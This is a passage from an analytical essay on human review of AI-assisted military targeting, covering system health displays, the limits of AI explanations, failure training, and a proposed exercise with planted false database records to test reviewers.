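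Visible system health means showing the officer which of her sources are working and how old their information is. The crew of the *Gettysburg* fired partly because they did not know that their identification system was faulty. A clear warning might have prevented this, but the accident does not show how crews respond to one. A health display would also miss some failures. It could have marked the Minab record as years old only if the database stored the date someone last actually checked the information, not just the date someone last copied the file.

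*Black Box Warfare* found that explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to an AI's advice, but it did not show that they became better at judging that advice. Explanations also help least when the software and its users rely on the same bad data. Software could accurately explain that it had recommended the Minab compound because the database listed the site as a naval base, and the explanation would make the mistake look well founded.

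Training on failures has better support, though mainly from civilian experiments. The closest military evidence comes from Hurault's study, in which aircrew made far fewer errors after a short practice session with feedback. They judged positions on terrain rather than a particular model's typical mistakes, so a navy would need to repeat the test with its own software.

Armed forces could measure how much of their error comes from shared data by planting 50 false records, such as a school still listed as a barracks, in a training copy of the target database during an exercise. The organisers could put the contradicting evidence for 25 of the records in the same database and the evidence for the other 25 in a separate one, then count how many false targets the reviewers caught in each group. If reviewers caught 20 in the first group and two in the second, money would be better spent on connecting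 them to the second database than on training them to be more sceptical.
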